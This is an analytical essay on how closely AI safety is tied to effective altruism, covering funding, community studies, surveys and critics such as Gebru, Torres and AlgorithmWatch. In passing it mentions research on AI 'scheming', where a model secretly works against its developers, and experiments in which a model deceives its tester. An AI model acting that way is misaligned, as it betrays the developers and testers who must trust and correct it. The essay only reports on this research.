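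Holden Karnofsky, an influential effective altruist and co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, at first refused to support AI safety. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). He agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence. But he admitted knowing little about AI, and he took it as a bad sign that few of the people who ought to know about such things endorsed MIRI's mission and its ability to carry it out.

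In 2015 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that later became Coefficient Giving, reversed the decision. Its staff had talked informally with researchers and investors who were worried about catastrophe, and Karnofsky also credited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The silence of outside experts had counted against MIRI in 2011, but by 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

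Effective altruists took up AI safety from a small group of people who were already concerned about it, then funded much of what turned that group into a field.

The influence may also have run the other way. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, claims that effective altruists developed longtermism "so that AI safety could be the most important cause". Elmore said this in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* and presented it as a personal view. It is too simple, because longtermists also drew on decades of philosophical work about obligations to future people. (Gebru and Torres look for a common ancestor of both movements in an older bundle of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL.)

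### A community that makes its own knowledge

Sam Bankman-Fried's giving prompted the most detailed study of how AI safety and effective altruism (EA) overlap. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who became a billionaire by running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2022 his new Future Fund began giving money to EA and longtermist causes, including AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, had been meeting people from this community around Berkeley for years. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she expected the money to give a small, tight-knit group far more influence. FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the group kept growing.

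In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group bound by shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. A summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, lists the four activities they examined: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

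In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. The same community has supplied the student's worry, career plan and reading, though nobody ordered the student to do any of this.

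Ahmed gives examples of this overlap in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The effective altruist careers site 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It used to tell readers that many people worked on AI ethics and almost nobody on existential safety, and its job board pointed them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Researchers post their work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Ahmed says the community has also set up its own think tanks, as well as polling organisations whose figures on public fear of AI reach journalists and policymakers.

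The study is good evidence that such a community exists and of how it works, but much weaker evidence of how much of AI safety belongs to it. Ahmed says her team began its search for people who do AI safety work with the Future Fund, which supports EA causes. A search that starts there is more likely to find researchers with ties to EA than those without, so it can exaggerate how much of the field is connected to EA.

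Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in any depth. That is reasonable for a description of one group, but it means the study can't show that AI safety is unusually close-knit. Researchers in AI ethics also have conferences they prefer, sympathetic foundations and friends in the field.

The study itself appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about power and AI. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, sought out papers that had struggled to find a publisher, and Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Like-minded authors reviewing each other's papers is also one of the habits that critics dislike in AI safety. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers in the issue were too negative about a community or generalised too much about people. Metcalf took this as pressure not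 to criticise, and he may be right.

Some of Ahmed's findings go against the simple claim that AI safety is EA. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as earnest, and not all of them called themselves effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Some computer science professors thought of the Future Fund's money as an ordinary grant and used it to get out of teaching for a term. She also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

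That last group makes it hard to count effective altruists. Someone who wears the shirt and goes to the parties but rejects the label could reasonably be counted either way.

### Complaints from inside

People who work on AI safety have made some of the same criticisms as Ahmed. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. Nine said it relied too much on abstract arguments, chiefly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, and eight said it was too insular. McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, so more may have agreed.

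The eight who complained of insularity meant different things by it. Two thought their colleagues had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, including Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI and pointed out that both groups want independent audits and more testing before release. Others wanted closer ties with universities, or more respect for social scientists. Two thought jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, made newcomers feel they had walked into a cult.

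Richard Ngo argued that the movement is too "structurally power-seeking". It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in companies and governments, and favours people who already worry about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants. Ngo thought some of this was justified, but an outsider can't easily tell whether people are gathering power to prevent a catastrophe or because they want power.

McLean warned readers not to rely heavily on the results. He picked people partly for seniority and partly because he could reach them, and all of them accepted to some degree that AI could be an existential risk. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

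The interviews are also becoming historical records. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, arguing that they had no capable models to experiment on, but by the time of the interview he thought the best work was all empirical.

Most of these complaints apply at least as well to the rationalists as to EA. Rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think more clearly, and their main forum is LessWrong. They have many friends among effective altruists, but someone can spend years on LessWrong without giving to charity.

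Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share offices, homes and partners, sometimes with the people who fund them. Researchers who want to post on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, grew out of another organisation whose founder had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

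The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. The criticism is more credible because Transformer had little to gain from embarrassing its donor.

These ties could make mistakes in research harder to catch, though they don't prove that any of it is wrong. Transformer quotes a group of scientists who compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to talk, and they read too much into the animals' gestures. The scientists say that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers reporting rogue behaviour in AI, and that people who already expect such behaviour may see it too easily. The scientists still want others to take the risk seriously.

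In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie read ten alignment papers to see whether outsiders had checked the work. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The result is tentative because one person read only ten papers, and without a comparison group it may reflect the habits of machine learning in general.

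Some people defend the field's insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Academia can be insular too, and academics marry one another so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples have finding jobs at the same university.

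These are good reasons to publish quickly, but weaker reasons to have work checked mainly by friends, since a team can post its results the day it finishes and still pay reviewers it doesn't know to look for errors.

### Who belongs

The Effective Altruism Survey is the best source on the people in EA. Forlini reports that 70% of respondents to the 2024 survey leaned left and fewer than 5% placed themselves on the right. 68.8% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. About 2,000 people chose to take part, and the organisers acknowledge that nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement.

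A survey of effective altruists can show that many of them work on AI safety, but it can't show what share of AI safety workers are effective altruists.

The number of AI safety workers is hard to estimate. *Field Building Analysis* gives a 2025 estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them technical and 500 non-technical. That can't include everyone who writes about the subject. By ETO's broad definition, researchers published roughly 56,000 AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or more than 90 for each of the 600 technical workers. The headcount evidently covers a much smaller group of specialists, where EA's presence is likely to be greatest.

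The field is small, but its technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2020 and its non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, the field doubles in roughly three years, so at least half of the people in it in 2025 had probably joined since about 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Many of the newcomers must have heard about AI risk from the news rather than from an EA group.

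Effective altruists seem much more common among AI safety's leading figures than in the field as a whole. To argue that they do unusually valuable work, MacAskill quotes a colleague's list of thirteen influential people in the field who are "at the very least EA-adjacent", including Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Gleave and Hubinger. But everyone on the list qualified by having posted or commented on EA's online forum and by seeming close to EA in the colleague's opinion. "Adjacent" is broad enough to cover both regular donors to malaria charities and people who went on the forum to argue with them.

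The list shows that many leading researchers have taken part in EA's discussions, but not what share of the 1,100 have done so or what share would accept the label.

### Following the money

Funding is better documented than friendships. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus between 2016 and 2023. MIRI received $14 million, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit, received $30 million in 2017. They also list $211 million for a research centre at Berkeley, but this is probably a misprint, since it would leave only about $15 million for all other recipients over eight years.

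Giving then rose to roughly $100 million a year, about three times the earlier average, though the two totals behind these figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of work. Transformer counts more than $205 million from January 2024 to shortly after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

Coefficient's share of AI safety funding depends on what counts as funding. *Field Building Analysis* puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. Coefficient's $100 million would be around four-fifths of that. The true share may be lower, since the figures come from different sources and Coefficient may have given more in 2025 than in 2024. But even at half that share, one donor would still provide around 40% of the field's charitable money. Transformer's description of EA-linked funders as dominant therefore looks fair for philanthropy.

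Philanthropy, however, no longer pays for most of the work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy in what had been a "one-donor field" around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others founded institutes or programmes. Britain's £100 million taskforce alone had a budget about equal to a year of worldwide charitable giving to AI safety. Investors expecting a profit have also put about $268 million into safety startups.

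AI companies also fund safety research. MacAskill estimates that someone starting in technical safety at certain employers could earn around $1 million a year, including shares.

New sources of money don't always bring in new people. The American government's centre for testing AI, for example, hired its head of safety from the circle that produced METR. EA's share of the funding could also rise again. MacAskill expects the growing value of AI companies to give hundreds of people large sums to donate, and thinks the new donations will total billions of dollars.

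It is harder to show that the donors got what they wanted. OpenAI took $30 million from EA's largest funder, and in 2026 OpenAI's president was among the biggest donors to a network that opposes AI regulation. The grant didn't make OpenAI's leaders reliable allies of the safety movement. Some of McLean's interviewees thought such support had been a mistake from the start. Daniel Filan asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people terrified of climate change.

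Donors' influence on research topics is also unclear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". *A Genealogy of AI Safety* complicates his explanation, since it traced only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, while scientists gave the subject about 37 times as much attention as that sum would predict.

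The $1 million may understate grantmakers' influence, because a grant to a training programme can support interpretability research without mentioning it. But Anthropic's example, or plain curiosity, may well have mattered more than any donor's preferences.

Critics worry more about funding for policy work, because it can affect laws. In the discussion with Hendrix, Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, which place advisers in lawmakers' offices at a donor's expense. He asked how many other views of AI that money crowds out.

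This is a reasonable worry even if every fellow gives honest advice. A senator who wants to know about bias in lending software has to find an expert, while an expert on catastrophic risk may already work in the office. The defence is that legislators choose whose advice to follow, and that a Congress short of technical knowledge is better off with some experts than with none. To show that the fellows served their funders, a critic would need evidence beyond the budget of what they advised and whether they would have said the same without the funding.

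### What effective altruists and safety researchers believe

Effective altruists don't mostly agree that AI comes first, as they would if EA and AI safety had the same beliefs. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey's questions on priorities, which about 1,850 people answered. Around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty.

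Respondents also said how they would divide EA's resources. On average, they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, which include AI, 36.6% to helping people in the near term and 24.3% to helping animals in the near term. *EA Survey*, a write-up of a different round of the survey, breaks the average answers down by cause:

| Cause | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
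| AI risks | 23.2% |
| Farm animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

In that round, the average respondent would have spent less than a quarter of EA's resources on AI. But support for work on AI risks has risen steadily since the survey first covered it, and animal welfare is the only other cause to show a steady rise.

Ballan reports that people's involvement in EA best predicted their priorities. Highly engaged respondents cared more about AI and animals, while the less engaged preferred global health and climate change. This fits an Open Philanthropy researcher's comment to Taillandier and colleagues that the movement's leaders had moved towards existential risk and might seem out of touch with everyone else. Critics who judge EA by its most prominent members will see a movement focused on AI, though its ordinary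 donors may still be funding global health.

Longtermism has less support among effective altruists than its critics might expect. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers separate samples of effective altruists and alignment researchers, describes the effective altruists as lukewarm about it. That description is based mainly on whether they liked EA's shift towards longtermist causes and whether they thought those causes should be EA's main focus. Someone could accept the philosophy and still answer no to the second question, perhaps because they doubt that anyone knows how to help people a thousand years from now.

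EA's philosophy led some people to AI safety. A graduate student told Taillandier and colleagues that the arguments about AI had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He turned to a career in AI safety for moral rather than scientific reasons, after studying population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how to value the lives of people who may or may not come to exist.

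But people can worry about AI without holding that philosophy. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within twenty years can object simply because they don't want to die. And an effective altruist who considers that fear far-fetched can keep funding malaria nets without violating any of the movement's principles.

AI safety researchers also disagree among themselves. In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog identifies two especially influential groups. One includes MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI, and believes that disaster is likely and that AI development should pause or stop. The other includes METR and Anthropic, and works on practical techniques for making current kinds of AI safer.

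McLean found similar divisions among the 17 experts. Seven gave some credence to the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it. Any shared creed in AI safety amounts to little more than the belief that AI could go very badly wrong and that people can do something about it.

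### Separation or rebranding?

MacAskill thinks AI safety has outgrown EA. He writes that it has its own institutions and momentum, and that AI safety groups are displacing EA groups on university campuses. Some people who work on AI now regard EA as a "legacy movement" that will fade away, and think that's fine. Others want EA to return to working on poverty and animal welfare.

MacAskill rejects both ideas. He wants EA to help society through the arrival of AI that matches human abilities, including problems that AI safety often leaves out, such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups and the governance of outer space. He also denies having left EA for AI, because he sees his work on AI as what EA's principles now imply. By that standard, someone who works only on AI can still be fully an effective altruist.

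The evidence that EA is fading is mixed. About 40% fewer people answered the 2024 survey than the 2022 one, but Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* that 25% more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025. The authors work for the centre, and their figure covers only its own programmes. It shows that the centre's events and groups recovered, but it doesn't show whether EA kept its influence on AI safety.

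Other effective altruists complain that colleagues are dropping the name. Local EA groups have taken neutral titles, university groups have become AI safety or "AI security" programmes, and 80,000 Hours, which once compared every sort of cause, now concentrates on AI. One critic says people used to merely avoid mentioning EA but some now disparage it, and fears they will pursue influence for so long that they forget why they wanted it.

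Whether a group has separated from EA or only rebranded depends on what changes besides its name. A student EA group that becomes an AI safety group but keeps its organisers, donor and reading list has only rebranded. If, two years later, most of its members are people who joined because they had read about AI in the news and who have no interest in giving away a tenth of their income, the group has separated from EA, even if its founders meant only to change the name.

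EA groups seem to be rebranding, and the people who come to their events also seem to be changing. In a partly fictionalised account, the same critic describes a retreat run by a former EA group that had changed its name but kept its list of causes. Only three or four of the 25 guests were vegetarian or vegan, where the critic would once have expected most to be, and a talk about earning money to give it away met with polite puzzlement.

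The critic also objects to a popular introductory course from BlueDot, a training organisation, because a summary of AI's risks in its readings covers discrimination, copyright and the exploitation of workers before catastrophe. Some people who had finished the course seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. If EA were using AI safety as a front, one would expect people who took the course to have heard of EA's main concern.

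Some people surely drop the label for convenience. Links to EA have been a political liability since Bankman-Fried's disgrace, so a group that keeps its EA donor and EA staff has an obvious reason not to advertise them. But the reluctance to use the name predates the scandal. In 2019, Ahmed was already meeting people in EA clothing who denied being effective altruists. Whether people use the label is therefore poor evidence of their ties to EA. Who pays them, whom they hire and what they would refuse to do for a donor are more useful evidence.

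### Four verdicts

The claim that AI safety and EA share an origin is mostly wrong. AI safety is older, and Karnofsky turned MIRI down before Open Philanthropy began to support it. Critics could more accurately say that effective altruists built much of the modern field, including its fellowships, nonprofits and career advice.

The claim of shared funding is the best supported of the four. It was almost entirely true before about 2023 and still holds for charitable money, but not for the field as a whole, because governments and AI companies now pay for so much of the work.

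Many of the AI safety specialists of ten years ago were probably effective altruists, and effective altruism remains common among the field's leaders. Nobody has shown what proportion of today's AI safety workers are effective altruists. The field's growth suggests that the proportion is falling, and a survey that asked a broad sample of workers directly could establish what it is.

The claim that AI safety and effective altruism share beliefs is the weakest. The most committed effective altruists tend to rank AI highly as a cause, but the wider movement is split between AI, poverty and animal welfare, and people can fear AI without accepting any of EA's philosophy. Chau's description of AI safety as a "fusion" with effective altruism fits an influential group within the field much better than the field as a whole.

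## Critics who trace AI safety to its ideas and to the AI industry

Effective altruism (EA) may have shaped what AI companies build and why, even if most safety researchers today aren't effective altruists. Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher whom Google fired in 2020, made this case early. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), she accused the movement of driving a race to build harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" WIRED published the essay on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

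### A race in the name of safety

In Gebru's account, effective altruists decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was the world's most pressing problem because it might exterminate humanity. They also thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they tried to make sure it would be benevolent. Rich people who shared the worry paid for organisations to build it. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed $1 billion when they founded OpenAI in 2015, and it said it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Five years later OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, and other companies raced to build larger ones.

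Gebru argues that competition then weakened the safeguards. OpenAI had restricted people from sharing realistic computer-generated faces on social media. New rivals such as Stability AI called measures like this "paternalistic", and OpenAI dropped the restriction. She also thought money was steering research. A safety workshop at one of the largest machine-learning conferences was offering $100,000 in best-paper prizes, sponsored by Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

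Some connections in this account are weak. Musk and Thiel had spoken at EA conferences, but that doesn't make them effective altruists. Stability AI had a commercial reason to attack a competitor's restrictions. Google was already developing large language models, so nobody knows how much later the race would have started without OpenAI.

Gebru's central claim is stronger, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends the safety movement. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI executives mean what they say about extinction. It cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, but it also shows that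 someone can sincerely fear AI and go on to run a company that builds it, which was Gebru's complaint.

### Seven ideologies

Gebru later looked for a deeper cause with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. According to *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* on the news site Truthdig, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the site. Their main paper on it appeared in April 2024 in the journal *First Monday*, which also published Ahmed's study of the AI safety community.

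The letters stand for seven movements or beliefs. These definitions follow Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely
- Extropianism, the belief that people should settle space and create or become "posthuman" minds
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
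- cosmism, which is nearly the same as Extropianism
- rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason
- effective altruism
- longtermism

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, argues that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics. The first eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and they used intelligence tests to rank people. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave that looked to new technology instead, and place the seven ideologies in it. One link is the word "transhumanism", which the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society, put forward in 1957. The organised movement came about thirty years later.

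Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread among those trying to build AGI. They say these attitudes produce technology that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its makers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account. Believers also expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, and with so much at stake, each wants to build it first.

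The paper also includes an argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task because they know what it's supposed to do and where, but they can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build AI for specific purposes.

### When an idea's origin counts against it

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of different factors. A loan auditor might well use regression to show that a bank discriminates, and the bank could not rebut that finding by pointing to Galton's opinions about race.

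But where a claim came from can matter when people accept it on trust. A patient who learns that a drug's manufacturer pays the doctor who recommended it has reason to doubt the advice, but much less reason to doubt a good clinical trial of the drug. Similarly, when someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80% from intuition, it's fair to ask what else that person believes and who their friends are. Those questions matter less when someone runs an experiment in which a model deceives its tester, because a researcher who dislikes the whole movement can repeat the experiment.

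Origins also matter if the objectionable part of an old idea survives in the new one. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity that measured a person's worth, and an argument about AI that relied on the same concept would have the same faults. But most arguments about losing control of AI require only the claim that a system could become better than people at particular things, such as hacking, persuasion and planning.

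AI safety did inherit some ideas from eugenics. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, discusses selecting embryos to produce more intelligent people. Critics can object to that directly and cite the history of eugenics for good examples of how such schemes go wrong. But that history has very little bearing on whether Bostrom is right that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control.

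Tracing a field's origins is probably most useful for explaining why it studies some dangers and ignores others. People who have all read the same books may overlook a problem that none of the books mention.

### What company safety frameworks leave out

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, uses the TESCREAL thesis in this way. Silva and Oduro examine the frameworks in which leading AI developers say which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards. For instance, a company might promise to tighten its security if tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

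These frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, so if a model systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for jobs or housing, the framework wouldn't require the company to act. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use.

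They use the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter to explain the omission. Wynter argues that modern Western thought treats wealthy white men as if they were all of humanity. On this view, people call a harm a catastrophe if it threatens those men and "bias" if it falls on Black people. The critics quote Geoffrey Hinton, who told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

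Silva and Oduro's count of research papers shows a similar gap. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it the main subject. Harms with a direct effect on society come up in 78% of the ethics papers but 11% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro had said in advance which results would count against their view, but their definitions of safety and ethics guaranteed part of the gap.

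They conclude that the exclusion is "a feature of the communities' intellectual roots and goals" rather than an accident. Their evidence is much stronger for the exclusion than for its cause. A framework for catastrophes also leaves out car crashes and most fraud, which hurt people of every race. Meta's 2025 framework concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, although Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, had long dismissed fears of extinction. Meta had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework, so the safety movement may well have influenced its contents. That would be evidence of the movement's political success rather than of its intellectual roots.

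Silva and Oduro's better argument comes from their examples, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. If software like that shortened 10,000 lives across a country, it would kill more people than most disasters, yet it might never set off a trigger designed for a single dramatic event. Anyone who cares about the number of deaths has a reason to want that fixed, whatever they think of Wynter or eugenics.

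### Opponents in the same bundle

Ozy Brennan objects to the TESCREAL label mainly because it covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Torres and Gebru apply the label to both. But Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

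Brennan grants that the label captures something, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because they all believe in elections. A reader who doesn't know about transhumanism is likely to be confused by either man's writing.

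Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise other planets. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the bundle, similarly cautions that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI. These qualifications make the paper's thesis easier to defend but less relevant to AI safety, since someone could study how to control AI systems while hoping that nobody builds AGI.

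Brennan also accuses Torres of treating thought experiments as plans. Bostrom has argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Torres asks what people who reason this way would refuse to do if they thought paradise was at stake. Brennan replies that philosophers often discuss repugnant conclusions, and that effective altruists usually look for reasons to reject this one. They call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train". Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop, so Torres's worry is reasonable.

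Brennan argues that much of the disagreement is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. For a longtermist who thought AI was harmless, even that risk might justify banning aeroplanes. Because longtermists think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous, they don't campaign for such a ban. If they became convinced that AI was safe, the same philosophy would lead them to work on something else.

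### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics who are not concerned with eugenics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Richard Seymour makes this case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when AI insiders warn of human extinction, they are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

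Alexander's best reply is that people outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also lists people who left AI companies to warn about the danger, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

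This makes a corporate plot unlikely, but a sincere warning can still distract people from other dangers. A parent who fears kidnappers, for example, may forget to fasten a child's seat belt.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction stories make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present effects on society, or about its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them much more.

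This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it goes against the distraction argument. However, reading a few headlines is very different from hearing about extinction for years, and people can say they are equally concerned about two problems while acting on only one. The experiments also tested members of the public, while many critics worry more about politicians and funders.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the complaint about funders with an analogy in which governments neglect the risk of drones hitting passenger jets, and nearly all the money for drone safety goes to bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. But nobody is trying to breed such dogs, while several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligent AI.

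Greenwood is right that a dollar or an hour can go to only one project. A legislative committee that spends its only AI hearing on biological weapons won't discuss lending software at it. The trade-off is less clear for private donors. Someone who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have spent it on malaria nets, in which case people who audit lending software have lost no funding. To measure the effect on funding, researchers would need to find out what donors and legislators would have done if they had never heard of existential risk.

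### AlgorithmWatch's middle position

AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI carries long-term risks but refuses to make AGI the sole focus. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They complain that people talk about AGI as if it were bound to arrive, so the public debate is about how to align it, and citizens don't get to ask whether they want it or who should be allowed to build it. This objection would still apply if companies could build AGI next year, and the question of permission would then be more urgent.

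Loi and colleagues also object to how longtermists calculate benefits. Suppose a programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, it saves 8,000 lives on average, so a health programme that is certain to save 100,000 people is better. But if a trillion people might live in the future, the first programme saves about a million lives on average and becomes the better choice. They argue that a calculation like this can override almost any duty to living people, including the duty to respect their human rights.

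The probabilities in these calculations are personal judgements about events that have never happened, unlike the observed frequencies of coin tosses. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists also favour dangers that are easy to model. In one scenario they describe, AI could weaken human rights, which could damage democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as a misaligned AI, though they admit their claim of bias needs empirical research.

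These critics go furthest when they say that longtermists and people who work on present harms can't have a genuine dialogue, because "one framework is designed to override the other". That is true of the strictest longtermists. But while AlgorithmWatch defines longtermism as holding that far-future effects should *dominate* decisions, Brennan defines it as holding that they are *among* the most important considerations. People who hold the milder view can support both kinds of work, and Brennan notes that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people.

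The sums also matter less if the danger is large. At a 10% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 800 million people alive today, without counting anyone unborn. Loi and colleagues would answer that the 10% is another personal judgement. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figure but not to treat the risk as zero, and AlgorithmWatch does not treat it as zero.

Loi and colleagues argue that rules meant to prevent human extinction may cost AI companies little in the near term, while rules on manipulation or energy use would affect products they already sell. A company can therefore, they say, pay for safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for what it does today. Their argument applies much less to proposals to pause AI development, which would stop companies from releasing their next products.

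### Too close to the companies

In 2026 several critics accused effective altruism of being too friendly with AI companies to restrain them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, says the movement has also grown too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Accelerationists make the opposite complaint, that effective altruists are stifling the industry.

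The main example is Anthropic, which Torres (2026) calls "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres also describes Dario Amodei as one of the very first effective altruists. Torres expects the company's IPO to send billions of dollars to EA causes, and thinks this should worry people because of how the movement has used money before. Bankman-Fried took a well-paid finance job after MacAskill encouraged him to earn money to give away, and is now in prison for fraud. An organisation that MacAskill co-founded spent nearly $20 million on a grand estate in Oxfordshire for events.

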